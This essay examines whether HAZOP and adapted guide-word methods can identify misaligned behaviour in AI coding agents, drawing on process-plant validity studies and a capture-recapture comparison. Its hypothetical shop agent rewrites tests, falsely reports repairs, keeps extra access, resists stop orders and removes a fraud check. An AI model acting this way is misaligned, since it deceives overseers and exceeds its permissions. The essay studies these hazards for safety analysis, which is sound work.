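HAZOP gives some protection against a hasty diagnosis because the same underlying problem tends to come up several times. Rushton and colleagues call this redundancy "two bites of the cherry", though they add that it can make meetings tedious. A team might attribute the false report to a misread log and the borrowed password to an unclear limit. When the team then considers an agent that acts to prevent a stop, which is harder to explain innocently, someone may recheck the earlier rows, but people tired from several afternoons of meetings may not.

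### One cause behind several deviations

HAZOP teams consider deviations one at a time. The Ministry of Defence guide lists this focus on single failures as a disadvantage of the method, and BSI notes that a serious hazard sometimes involves interactions between several parts. The limitation is tolerable for most equipment, because a valve sticking and a thermometer breaking on the same day is usually a coincidence.

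By contrast, a hidden aim could cause several deviations at once. An agent trying to make its work look successful might rewrite a test, report a repair it never made, and hold on to access that would help it do the same again. The team would see three deviations in three rows, each with its own cause and safeguard. If it then judged the safeguards to be independent, it would badly underestimate the risk.

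Suppose, for illustration, that the automated tests miss one broken page in 20 and the reviewer misses one in 10. The chance that both miss a broken page is the chance that the tests miss it multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses it *given that the tests have missed it*. If the two are independent, this is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or one broken page in 200. If the reviewer relies on the test results, the reviewer may miss every fault that the tests miss, which would raise the figure tenfold to one in 20. Both figures assume that the agent has not altered the tests.

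Chemical engineers know this problem from human error. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, gives the example of a plant restart at which everyone is exhausted. If fatigue makes a maintenance worker and an operator each 20 times as likely to make an error, the chance that both do is 20 × 20 = 400 times what it would be at their ordinary error rates. According to H2Tools, a hydrogen safety website, the Bhopal disaster, the 1984 release of toxic gas from an Indian pesticide plant, involved up to seven failures, and some of the failed layers of protection were not independent.

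Defenders of the method have several good answers. BSI recommends following a HAZOP with fault tree analysis, in which engineers trace how several failures could combine to cause an accident. NOPSEMA (2022) says hazard identification should recognise combinations of failures even when they appear highly unlikely. The Process Improvement Institute rejects some teams' rule that a study need not consider "double jeopardy", and treats the failure of every safeguard at once as a normal part of discussing each scenario. Primatech recommends adding "global nodes" that represent the whole process, so that the team also considers events that affect many parts together, such as a flood or a power cut.

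Teams may not follow this advice in practice. H2Tools describes a new safety coordinator who had worked at a plant where studies considered multiple failures. Her new team leader seemed to regard their disagreement over this as a minor technical detail, while she thought it a fundamental flaw. BSI says that teams can overcome the problem of linked parts by carrying the implications of a deviation from one part to the next, but that in practice they often don't.

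The global node looks like the most promising answer to the single-deviation problem for AI agents. The same model writes the code, edits the tests and drafts the report, so a team could create a global node for the model and ask what would happen if it pursued a different aim in all three tasks. This is an easy addition that takes perhaps ten minutes. But the usual entries for a global node are floods, power failures and human factors, which engineers list because they have seen them happen. A fault tree also depends on what people have already thought of, because its branches meet at a shared cause only if somebody has drawn that cause. Adding a global node therefore does little to solve the problem unless the team has already thought of a hidden aim.

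### An intent that nobody has fully written down

A deviation is a departure from what was intended, which for a pipe is usually a number. In the Ministry of Defence's worked example, a tanker refuels a ship at 500 litres a minute, with a stated maximum pressure at the pump. Everyone in the room can agree that "more flow" means more than 500 litres a minute.

The shop's coding agent has a ticket with a sentence or two about failed payments. The rest of its intended behaviour is spread across the developer's published documents, the training data and the shop engineers' unspoken expectations. Two sensible engineers could disagree about whether reading the customer database to reproduce the fault counts as "more" access than the repair needs, and no drawing would settle the question. BSI says the design intent should be as correct and complete as possible, but treats verifying it as outside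 the study.

The intent itself may change during a task. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for generating safety tests for AI agents, defines "objective drift" as the gradual reinterpretation, weakening or replacement of an agent's original goal over a long task. Each step may be a small and reasonable change from the last, so a team that compared each step only with the one before would find no deviation.

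The team is also likely to be incomplete. When a contractor has designed a system, BSI wants people from both the contractor and the client on the team, but an online shop will rarely persuade the company that trained the model to send someone.

Engineers who defend HAZOP would say that none of this is new. BSI acknowledges that most written design intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions, but it expects the team to consider abnormal conditions and undesirable activities too. Its definition of design intent includes *desired* as well as specified behaviour, so the shop can state what it wants even if nobody put it in the ticket. Lihou (1990), writing about the lessons of the Piper Alpha oil platform fire, complained that studies that slavishly follow the classical sequence often fail to ask questions about the basic concept. He favoured studying the concept earlier, with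 a statement of function clear and succinct enough for one or two deviations to cover every way of failing to achieve it.

That last piece of advice doesn't work well for an agent. The shortest accurate statement of its function is something like "do what the shop would want", and the guide word "other than" then covers every possible misdeed without suggesting a particular one. Rushton and colleagues noticed the same problem in ordinary plants, where some guide words are catch-alls that are hard to cover fully. The invented study did better with a longer intent that mentioned access, reporting and stopping separately, because each phrase was specific enough to apply the guide words to.

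On balance, the defenders' position is stronger, though for a slightly different reason from the one they give. An incomplete intent weakens a HAZOP, but the team has to write some intent before it can start. For many companies, this may be the first time anyone has written down which access an agent needs and what its reports must contain. IEC also advises teams to review existing studies at regular intervals in case the intent has changed, which seems especially sensible when the supplier can replace the model behind an agent from one month to the next.

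### Harm without a deviation

The last difficulty arises when an agent does its job but still causes harm. Suppose it finds that the shop's fraud check is rejecting some valid cards, so it removes the check. Customers can now pay, the tests pass unchanged, and the agent accurately reports that it removed a step that was blocking payments. A month later, the shop discovers that it has made many sales to people using stolen cards.

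*ForesightSafety-SAGE* classes this kind of behaviour as "negative side effects", in which the agent follows the explicit objective but neglects harm to resources, other people or safety boundaries. If the team took its design intent from the ticket, or if training rewarded the model for closing tickets, the agent never deviated from that intent. Critics think the flaw extends beyond any one study. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that engineers have traditionally viewed safety as a problem of failures, while new kinds of cause have become more important as systems have grown more complex and tightly coupled.

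The defenders reply that design intent means what people want from a system, not what its training rewarded. BSI requires the intent to meet customers' expectations, and a shop expects to keep its fraud check. The guide word "as well as", applied to the repair, also makes the team consider what else might change when the payments start working.

This reply seems largely successful. It also covers "reward hacking", in which an agent exploits a scoring rule to appear successful while departing from the task's true goal. The rewritten test is an example. As with that test, the result depends on how the team words the intent. If somebody saves time by pasting in the ticket or the model's training objective, the study can miss the side effect too.

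Even a careful team will miss some harms. An agent might redesign the checkout page so that it works perfectly but pushes customers into buying things they do not need. If the shop had asked for higher sales and was pleased with the result, nobody at the meeting would call that a deviation, so the team would never ask about its consequences.

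## Guide words adapted for learned components, robots and attackers

The HAZOP of the coding agent used only the standard guide words, so a natural fix is to write new ones. Researchers have written sets for learned components (software parts whose behaviour comes from training), robots and attackers. The sets for attackers come closest to describing a misaligned agent, because they allow for an employee who misuses access their company gave them.

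### An underwater vehicle with a learned object detector

Qi and colleagues presented their method, HILLS, at an AI safety workshop in Vienna in July 2022. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and parks itself. A camera feeds a learned object detector, and the vehicle plans its path from what the detector reports. A fault in the detector may date from months before the vehicle enters the water, when somebody mislabelled the training images. The team therefore ran a separate HAZOP on each of three levels:

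| Level | Nodes | Examples of deviations | Examples of hazards and threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | User, hardware, data transmission | No action, wrong value | Erratic path, loss of communication |
| Development of the learned component | Data collection, labelling, data preprocessing, choice of training settings, deployment, localisation | Wrong label, attacked | Low accuracy, poisoned training data, wrong position |
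| Inside the learned component | Feature extraction, object detection | Imprecise extraction | Wrong output, lost image information |

They gave some old guide words new meanings. For example, "more" once meant too much water and now refers to a large amount of data. They also added five new guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that external attackers have altered).

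Qi and colleagues give no totals, but the extracts they printed contain 13 deviations, which lead to 14 distinct hazards and threats. The causes include broken sensors, labelling mistakes, unsuitable settings and attacks. None of the 14 concerns the system's objective, and "perturbed" is the only new guide word that implies a deliberate act.

This is weak evidence against the method, because an object detector has little that could be called an aim. The project also used reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for good results, to plan the vehicle's movements. A badly chosen reward could have taught the vehicle to pursue the wrong aim, but Qi and colleagues left the planner out of the paper for lack of space.

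Even so, their list of nodes suggests that five new guide words would probably not have helped much. It includes labelling and training settings but has no node for choosing the reward. With such a node, the ordinary guide word "other than" would have been enough to raise the problem.

In a related study of the same vehicle, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) used an extended HAZOP and fault trees to set safety requirements, then estimated the probability that the learned component would misclassify a random input. That measure is sensible for an object detector but could be badly misleading for a coding agent. If repairs fail on one task in 50 and the agent lies about every failure, only 2% of its reports are false, but someone relying on them would miss every failed repair.

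### Robots, and attributes taken from diagrams

HAZOP-UML, which Guiochet described in 2016, is more detailed about attributes than about guide words. It starts from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), which software engineers widely use to describe systems. One kind describes a task and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. Another shows the messages between a person and the robot, and a third shows the robot's modes and what makes it switch between them. The features of each diagram become the attributes, and every guide word has a predefined meaning for each attribute.

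One of the robots was a walking aid that helps elderly patients stand up. One condition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition describes a case where the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and may fall. Standing up has nine conditions, and six guide words apply to each, so the analyst has 54 possible deviations to consider.

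Guiochet's laboratory also tried the method on two factory robots, each with an arm on a mobile base. One analyst did most of each analysis in less than half a month.

| | Factory robot (2006–2009 project) | Walking aid | Factory robot (2011–2015 project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Deviations that led to a safety recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
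| Distinct hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

These totals combine the task and message diagrams. The mode diagram, which the laboratory tried only on the walking aid, added 215 deviations. Interpreting more deviations did not reliably uncover more hazards. The analyst of the earlier factory robot interpreted five times as many deviations as the analyst of the later one but found fewer hazards.

A safety analyst and robotics experts had already held a workshop on the walking aid's hazards, where they identified six of the 16 that HAZOP-UML later found. The other ten included the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Nobody knows how many hazards both the workshop and HAZOP-UML missed.

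Most of the 16 involve falls, collisions, fatigue or faulty alarms. One looks a little like resistance to correction, because the robot detects a problem, fails to switch to its safe mode and keeps moving. In another entry in the study, which resembles a false report, the robot registers too little charge when the battery has enough, and does not help the patient stand. The analyst listed hardware or software failure and specification error as possible causes, rated the severity as "none" and recommended nothing. That was reasonable for a walking aid, but an AI agent that gave a false account of its own state and so avoided a task would deserve a closer look.

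Guiochet warns that no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new domain, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them. He considers his own list sufficient for major hazards, but he bases this judgement on the three projects and accepts that it cannot be formally proved.

His way of choosing attributes may be more useful for AI agents than any new guide word, because it depends less on what the analyst already fears. Suppose a team at the online shop that had never heard of deceptive AI drew these diagrams for its coding agent. The task diagram would include the condition that customers can pay once the repair is finished. For a condition, HAZOP-UML defines "other than" as treating it as true when it is false, which covers a broken page that everyone believes is fixed. The message diagram would lead the team to consider commands that the agent sends to servers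 it should not be using, and the mode diagram would lead them to consider a stop order that fails to stop the agent.

HAZOP-UML would miss a false report in the correct format, because "other than", when applied to the content of a message, means data of the wrong type or number. None of the method's three diagrams has a place to record the agent's own goals.

### Deliberate deviations and dishonest insiders

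Security analysts consider intent because they assume that someone may cause a deviation on purpose. Winther, Johnsen and Gran (2001), in *Security Assessments of Safety Critical Systems Using HAZOPs*, adapted the method mainly by writing new guide words and attributes. An analyst builds a phrase that states whether the act is deliberate, what happens, which component it affects, and who or what is responsible. For example, the phrase could describe the deliberate manipulation of a firewall by an insider.

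Srivatanakul, Clark and Polack (2004), in *Writing Effective Security Abuse Cases*, thought those guide words too restricted to bring out analysts' creativity. They returned to the standard list and gave it new meanings for each "actor", a user or other system that interacts with the system under study. The analyst applies guide words to each actor's intent and capability.

Their test case is an online shop where customers browse, register and order, and an operator with a company login processes the orders. The tables fill 25 pages, though the team did not count the deviations or threats. Many entries concern outsiders, such as criminals who intercept payment details or set up a fake copy of the site. Others concern the operator, who might claim to have received more orders than customers sent, leak customers' details, or have enough access to alter orders as well as process them.

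An insider with authorised access is therefore covered, and in some detail. The definitions carry over to the coding agent with almost no change:

| Attribute and guide word | Meaning for an actor | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, as well as | Extra or contradictory actions occur, or the actor intends them | It repairs the page and also creates a permanent account for itself |
| Intent, other than | The actor uses its facilities for another purpose, abusing its privileges | It uses its right to edit files to rewrite the failing test |
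| Capability, more | The actor can achieve more than anyone intended | It can act as an administrator |
| Capability, as well as | The actor has other specific abilities besides those it needs | It can edit the tests that check its own work |

In 2004, Srivatanakul and colleagues described an actor that obeys every security rule in a seemingly innocent exchange while intending to pass information through a hidden channel. They were thinking about people and ordinary software, but this is also a fair description of a deceptive AI agent.

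A team that doesn't draw an AI agent as an actor could still use this method and miss the danger. A shop that rents its agent from a supplier could reasonably draw it as an actor, but most software teams would draw it as part of the shop's own system, which the method gives states and actions but no intent. The method does allow for software that does more than it should, but its example is a Trojan horse, a program in which an attacker has hidden functions.

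The team may also dismiss the idea because it can't think of a motive. In the online shop example, the operator who invents orders is "greedy". A coding agent doesn't want money or hold a grudge against its employer. If it misbehaves, the most likely reason is that its training rewarded passing tests, but an analyst looking for criminal motives might conclude that it has no reason to misbehave.

Some of the safeguards apply to AI agents better than the motives do. Srivatanakul and colleagues recommend giving the operator only the privileges the job needs, which limits a misaligned agent just as well. Companies also deter dishonest staff with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, but it is far from clear that either would influence an AI agent.

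### Language-model agents

There appears to be no guide-word study of a language-model agent from 2025 or 2026. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP in a long list of strategies that could help people build safer systems from language models. Other researchers are instead asking language models to do the analysis. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites a study of whether such models can carry out a HAZOP without human intervention. For STPA, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes software that creates a slot for every prompt and requires a language model to either fill it or give a reason why it does not apply. This guarantees that the model addresses every prompt, but not that it will think of the right hazard.

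McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) come closest to a plan for AI agents in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They want to connect developers who test what a general-purpose model can do with engineers who assess a product where people will use it, because the two groups rarely work together. They propose turning failures already known to AI researchers into "deviation classes", which would work somewhat like guide words. Reward hacking could be one class, and distributional shift, when a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on, could be another.

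The team would need to translate each class for the system it is studying. For a self-driving car that learned in France, it would ask whether German roads have different signs and whether the same signs mean the same thing. To cover reward hacking by the shop's coding agent, it would ask at each step how the agent could appear to succeed without doing the work. In answering, the team would very likely notice that the agent can edit its own tests.

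McDermid and colleagues call the proposal speculative. They write that deviation works for conventional systems because the scope is tight enough for engineers to say what the system is deviating from. The new classes would not supply the clear intent that the coding-agent study lacked. The proposal also relies on other people finding the failures first, since the classes would come from published research or developers' testing.

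### Do new guide words only find old dangers?

All the new guide words described here share that reliance, because in each case somebody had the danger in mind before writing a prompt for it. Qi and colleagues could add "perturbed" because attacks on learned components were already well known, and their tables list existing defences against several of them. Winther and colleagues added insiders to a security method when dishonest staff were already a familiar threat.

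This makes it hard to conclude that an adapted HAZOP would find misaligned behaviour unprompted. A team with the guide word "deceptively" would soon raise deception, but only because the word was on its list. The list then begins to resemble a taxonomy. "Perturbed", for example, covers much the same hazards as CISA's category of attacks targeting AI systems. It is more useful than the category because the team applies it to one node at a time and gets specific results, such as poisoned images during data collection and a planted backdoor at deployment. But neither covers a system that cheats of its own accord.

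Defenders of the method can reply that engineering normally improves this way. Once one analyst's insight is in a guide word, every later team can use it, including teams that would not have thought of it themselves. HAZOP-UML offers some support for this reply. An engineer, a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student did the three robot studies after training in Guiochet's laboratory, and Guiochet reports that engineers from several fields learned the method in a few days. On the walking aid, the method found ten hazards that the experts' workshop had missed, though colleagues and domain experts checked the analyst's work.

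The reply is convincing for dangers that somebody has already described, which now include deceptive and power-seeking behaviour. A company that deploys agents today has little reason to care whether its guide words were original. But the insight can take a long time to reach the people who need it. Security analysts had a prompt for deliberate acts by insiders in 2001, yet 21 years later the new guide words in HILLS covered deliberate acts only by external attackers.

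The reply also doesn't help analysts find dangers that nobody has described yet. For those, general guide words applied to well-chosen attributes seem more likely to work than a growing list of specific ones, since "other than" can lead an analyst to consider a repair falsely reported as complete, even if the guide word's author never imagined a coding agent.

A team could combine the two approaches by looking for both an innocent and a deliberate cause of every deviation. In the coding-agent study, this would double the number of prompts from 28 to 56, still far fewer than the 993 deviations the analyst considered for the walking aid.

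## Four methods tested against incidents at Finnish plants

Nobody could say how many of the walking aid's hazards both HAZOP-UML and the experts' workshop had missed. One way to estimate what a method misses is to take past incidents and check whether an analysis would have identified their causes. Suokas and Pyy (1988) did this for industrial plants in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*.

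The researchers collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and took another 18 from FACTS, an accident data bank. They used each description as evidence of what contributed to the incident, then judged which of these contributors four methods would have identified if analysts had applied the methods across the whole plant.

Two of the methods were HAZOP and FMEA. The third was action error analysis, in which analysts go through an operating procedure and ask what would happen if the operator got each step wrong in various ways. The fourth was the management oversight and risk tree (MORT), a tree-structured checklist of the ways management can fail to prevent an accident.

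| Where the contributor lay | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical subsystem | 0.66 |
| Human subsystem | 0.49 |
| Management and information subsystem | 0.33 |
| All contributors | 0.55 |

The methods would have missed about a third of the physical contributors, half of the human ones and two thirds of those involving management and information. The last two results are surprisingly poor, because action error analysis and MORT are meant to find human and managerial causes. The overall figure of 0.55 is for the four methods together, not HAZOP alone.

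### What the methods missed

Suokas and Pyy found that the hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, misdiagnosis of the process state, and design errors.

Maintenance errors may be hard to find partly because analysts focus on normal operation. Rushton and colleagues found that offshore companies varied in how far their HAZOPs covered start-up, shutdown and maintenance, although these are likely to be distinctly more hazardous than normal operation.

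Misdiagnosis means that the operator is wrong about what the plant is doing. An operator who believes a full tank is empty will open the inlet valve, which would be correct if the tank were empty. A HAZOP node normally has attributes for the level and the flow but none for what the operator believes about them. Suokas and Pyy concluded that this problem needed new methods.

A HAZOP can miss design errors, just as it can miss the coding agent's removal of the fraud check, because nothing departs from the stated intent.

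Even when the methods covered management and information, Suokas and Pyy expected them to do so mostly in general terms. For example, an analyst might write "training may be inadequate" without noticing that nobody had told the night shift about a new valve. The general entry is true of almost any plant, and a manager couldn't tell from it what to fix.

Later accidents in the United States suggest that these gaps persisted. *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017) lists 17 possible sources of omissions and errors in a HAZOP, with examples from accident investigations. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the analysts had evaluated safeguards without considering human error. In another case, workers could transfer oleum, a highly corrosive acid, using an emergency power supply missing from the plant's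 drawings, and the analysts had no information about the hazards of doing so.

### Judging with hindsight

Suokas and Pyy judged what the four methods would have identified with a description of the incident in front of them, rather than running the methods on the plants and waiting to see what happened. Hindsight probably makes their figures too high. Anyone who knows that a vessel burst can see that "more pressure" leads to it, but a tired team without that knowledge might have moved on after a minute.

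Other features of the study probably make the figures too low. One is the assumption of a plant-wide analysis, which tends to be less detailed than a study of a single unit. In *Plant level safety analysis*, Toola compared a quick HAZOP of a whole pulp process with a more detailed one. The quick study identified the potential major hazards, but the detailed analysis was needed to find their causes, which are what Suokas and Pyy counted.

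If engineers had already guarded against the obvious hazards, those hazards would have caused few incidents, and the 69 descriptions would contain more than their share of difficult cases. It is hard to say whether this outweighs the effect of hindsight, so 0.55 is best read as roughly half.

The study also counts only incidents that happened and that someone described. A plant may contain a hazard that causes a disaster once in 500 years, and the study's results don't reflect whether a method finds it.

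*The quality assessment of safety analysis* (Rouhiainen, 1990) avoided part of the hindsight problem by examining real safety analyses. Rouhiainen developed a checklist for assessing their quality and tested it using critical incidents from the activities the analyses covered. The checklist revealed deficiencies in the analyses. But the study tested the checklist, and it does not provide better figures than the Finnish percentages.

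### Why HAZOP also scored 89% and 71%

Suokas had measured HAZOP before, with much better results of 89% coverage and 71% validity. *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988) explains that researchers did this kind of work because critics often called safety analyses incomplete, and little scientific evaluation existed to support or refute that criticism. It proposes three measures: reliability; coverage, which counts only hazards within the method's own search pattern; and validity, which uses the hazards in accident reports.

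Reliability measures how well teams agree. Caseley and colleagues express it as the number of hazards one person or team found divided by the number everyone in the experiment found. HAZOP's reliability reached 100% in only one of three experiments, and it fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted deviations and "determining factors", which are lasting conditions that make an accident more likely.

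The 89%, the 71% and the 0.55 can all be correct, because they have different denominators. Suppose a team carries out a HAZOP of a chemical reactor. The HAZOP and other methods together find 18 hazards of the kind that HAZOP looks for. The HAZOP finds 16 of these, so its coverage is 16 ÷ 18, or 89%. Accident reports from similar reactors contain 14 hazards, of which the team found ten, so the HAZOP's validity is 10 ÷ 14, or 71%. Investigators trace the same accidents to 20 contributors, including a poor handover between shifts and an unclear instruction. The team's record mentions 11 of these, and 11 ÷ 20 is 0.55.

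The study is the same throughout this example. Coverage is highest because it excludes hazards outside HAZOP's scope, and because the other methods may have missed the same hazards. Validity is measured against real accidents. Suokas and Pyy also used real incidents, but counted contributors throughout the plant and its management. This wider target is probably the main reason for the lower figure, since four methods together should otherwise find at least as much as HAZOP alone.

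In his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas attributed many omissions to the way people search. He studied HAZOP and work safety analysis and described both as closer to rules of thumb than to algorithms. He still concluded that safety analysis produces a large amount of valuable information for preventing accidents, and the 71% figure supports that conclusion.

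### From one distillation unit to 92 plants

J. R. Taylor, a risk analyst in Denmark, worked on the same problem for more than three decades. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) wrote that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. This standard is close to category coverage and is hard to meet, because a team must know that a type exists before it can list it as uninvestigated.

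*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) defined completeness in two ways, as the proportion of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds and as the proportion of the actual risk, measured as expected loss. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a plant has ten hazards, nine with an expected loss of $1,000 a year each and one with an expected loss of $91,000. A team that misses only the largest hazard has found 90% of the hazards but only 9% of the risk.

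Taylor and colleagues also wanted an analysis to have good "discrimination", meaning that a high proportion of the risks it identifies turn out to be real. Without this requirement, a team could make its analysis more complete by writing down everything it could imagine. Automated studies have had particular trouble with discrimination. *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*, by Pasman and Rogers, describes one system for which people judged only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios correct and useful. But in *Automated HAZOP revisited*, Taylor (2017) found after more than 30 years of use that combining automated and manual work significantly improved the quality of a HAZOP.

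The distillation unit separated methanol from another product at a Danish chemical company. The HAZOP led to 12 modifications of the unit's design. The team had applied it carefully, but their later action error analysis of the operating procedure led to 23 more.

Printing common causes on the analysis forms also seemed to help. The team had recorded nine potential disturbances in similar equipment in an earlier design for the plant. With the printed forms, it recorded 19 in the corresponding equipment of the distillation unit. Some of the improvement may have come from practice on the earlier design. Taylor and colleagues thought the list of causes was especially useful late in a long series of meetings, when imagination and patience were running out.

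The action error analysis used ten types of error:

- too early, too late or omitted
- too much or too little
- too long or too short
- in the wrong direction or on the wrong object
- the wrong action altogether

Taylor and colleagues called this list logically complete, yet the team overlooked a dangerous action because it had applied the list only to the normal procedure and not to the "recovery actions" that operators take after something has gone wrong. The study also excluded incidents during repair and maintenance.

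*Can Process Plant QRA Reduce Risk?* (Taylor, 2016) reports a much longer follow-up. Over 36 years, Taylor and his colleagues carried out quantitative risk analyses, which estimate how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do, for 92 plants. They supported these with HAZOPs and plant inspections, then recorded 26 major accidents. The analyses had missed five or six of the accidents (the paper gives both numbers) and predicted most of the others.

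This is better evidence than a hypothetical judgement, because the predictions were written down before the accidents. But it is not a fair test of recall, because the 26 leave out any hazard that a team found and the company removed before it caused an accident. Taylor was also assessing his own group's work. And he counted whole accidents, so a prediction could count as a success even if it missed several of the contributors that Suokas and Pyy would have counted.

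According to Taylor, four of the unidentified accidents were unpredictable with the knowledge available at the time. One was an explosion of hydrogen in a diesel storage tank. The team did not know that this could happen, although a published report described an earlier case. The unpredictability therefore seems to have come partly from analysts not having read the right report, and Taylor recommends that teams accompany every HAZOP with a study of past accidents. The analysts missed another accident because they left out operator and maintenance errors, which fits the Finnish results. Only 40 of the analyses included human error.

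In most of the other cases, people knew about the hazard and the accident happened anyway. At one plant, workers used a water hose to cool melted crystals in a vessel operating above 300 degrees. The analysts recommended removing the hose, and the plant did so the same day. Six months later the hose was back in use, and a steam explosion killed the foreman who was holding it.

### Counting safeguards instead of hazards

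*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) counts safeguards, so it does not need the missing list of hazards. It compares the safeguards recorded in 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia with those on each facility's engineering drawings. The researchers counted control systems, alarms that require someone to act, automatic safety functions, and mechanical protection such as pressure relief valves.

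Completeness varied significantly with the study leader's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method. It also tended to improve when teams revisited their HAZOPs. The researchers propose completeness as a standard indicator of quality.

The indicator is attractive because its denominator, the number of safeguards on the drawing, does not depend on what anyone can imagine. A team that overlooks half of the relief valves has probably not examined the plant carefully. But the indicator is little help in judging whether a team has found hazards that the designers never considered, since those will usually have no safeguard on the drawing. A team could record every safeguard correctly and still miss all the hazards that the designers missed.

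A company could run the same check on the coding agent by comparing the HAZOP record with the agent's permission settings, logs and approval steps. This would take an afternoon and catch a careless study. But if nobody had thought to protect the tests, the check would not reveal that the agent might rewrite one.

### What carries over to AI agents

The Finnish results are discouraging for the use of these methods to find misaligned behaviour. The four methods did badly in the areas of maintenance, diagnosis and information, and the coding agent does similar work that people used to do. It carries out a repair, interprets the test results and tells the reviewer what happened.

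The mix of causes alone would lower the overall figure. If 20% of the contributors to an agent's failures were physical, 40% were human or came from the agent's own actions, and 40% lay in management and information, the methods would identify 46% of them at the Finnish rates (0.2 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.46). This calculation is only an illustration, because the rates come from chemical processes in the 1980s and there is no strong reason to expect the same rates for software.

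Identifying hazards is probably harder with AI agents than it was at the plants, because none of the plants' equipment had aims of its own. If a stuck gauge misleads an operator about the state of a tank, a second gauge usually helps, but a second report from the coding agent does not help much if its training rewarded the first false one.

Methods for human error also assume a particular kind of mistake. The ten types of error from the distillation unit cover an operator who performs a required step badly. A team studying the coding agent could use "omitted" to find the trial purchase that never took place, and "wrong action" to find the rewritten test. None of the ten clearly suggests an agent that performs every required step and then creates an administrator account for itself. The ordinary HAZOP guide word "as well as" does suggest this, so analysts who treat an agent only as a fallible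 operator could lose that cue.

AI agents often leave detailed logs, which are better evidence than a plant worker's memory of a disturbance. Researchers could use these logs to repeat the Finnish study without its hindsight. They would give analysts a description of an agent and its permissions as they stood before a real incident, have them carry out a HAZOP, and only then compare the results with what the agent did. The sample would still leave out any behaviour that an agent had successfully concealed.

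## Two teams analysing the same system

The Finnish researchers needed accidents to find out what an analysis would have missed, but comparing two teams' analyses does not require any. When two teams analyse the same system separately, each team's list includes some hazards that the other overlooked, and the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many hazards both overlooked.

### Two contractors with the same requirement

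Organisations rarely pay for the same analysis twice, but the UK Ministry of Defence did when two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a mobile land platform. Both contractors worked to the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. Caseley and colleagues report that independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard logs halfway through this stage of the project and again at the end. A different auditor made each comparison, and the second did not see the first one's results.

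The teams were well matched. The ministry's assessor judged the main analysts on both teams competent practitioners. One team spent 344 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification, and the other spent 350.

Deciding which entries described the same hazard took judgement. One contractor wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level". These are close enough to count as a match, although the second could also cover noise that reveals a unit's position to an enemy. One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals, where the other wrote only "human error". Some entries had no counterpart. One contractor missed excessive vibration and the other missed inadequate ventilation, though both hazards are easy to think of.

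### Estimating what both teams missed

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, works the same way for hazards. The biologists catch some fish, tag them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

Let N be the unknown total number of hazards, N1 and N2 the numbers that the two teams found, and N12 the number that both found. The first team's recall is N1 / N. Nobody can calculate that directly, but the second team's list can stand in for the full set. The first team found N12 of the N2 hazards on it. If that list is a fair sample of all the hazards, the two fractions are equal:

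N1 / N = N12 / N2, and therefore N = N1 × N2 / N12.

At the end of the stage, the contractors had lists of 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 41 / 35, or about 46.9. There are two sets of figures for the midpoint because the ministry was then considering enhancements that it later dropped.

| | Midpoint, with enhancements | Midpoint, without enhancements | End |
|---|---|---|---|
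| Contractor 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Share found by Contractor 1 | 55% | 67% | 85% |
| Share found by Contractor 2 | 48% | 49% | 88% |

The two final lists together contained 46 different hazards, so by the estimate, both teams missed only about one. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the figures improved after the midpoint because the analyses had matured, which is plausible. They also say that differences between the two designs explained some of the earlier mismatch.

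But the result is sensitive to how readily an auditor accepts two entries as a match. If the second auditor had accepted 30 pairs instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 54.7 and the teams' shares of it would have fallen to 73% and 75%.

The contractors also disagreed about how severe some of the shared hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35. For two others, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. Still, a team studying the online shop's coding agent could list a false report as a hazard, rate it negligible and do nothing about it.

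### Hazards that neither team can imagine

Capture-recapture depends on the teams working independently and on every hazard being equally easy to find. The second condition almost never holds. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each finds 45 + 5 = 50. On average they share 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5 easy hazards and 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 hard ones, or 41 in all. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 hazards, which would mean each team had found 82% of them instead of the actual 50%.

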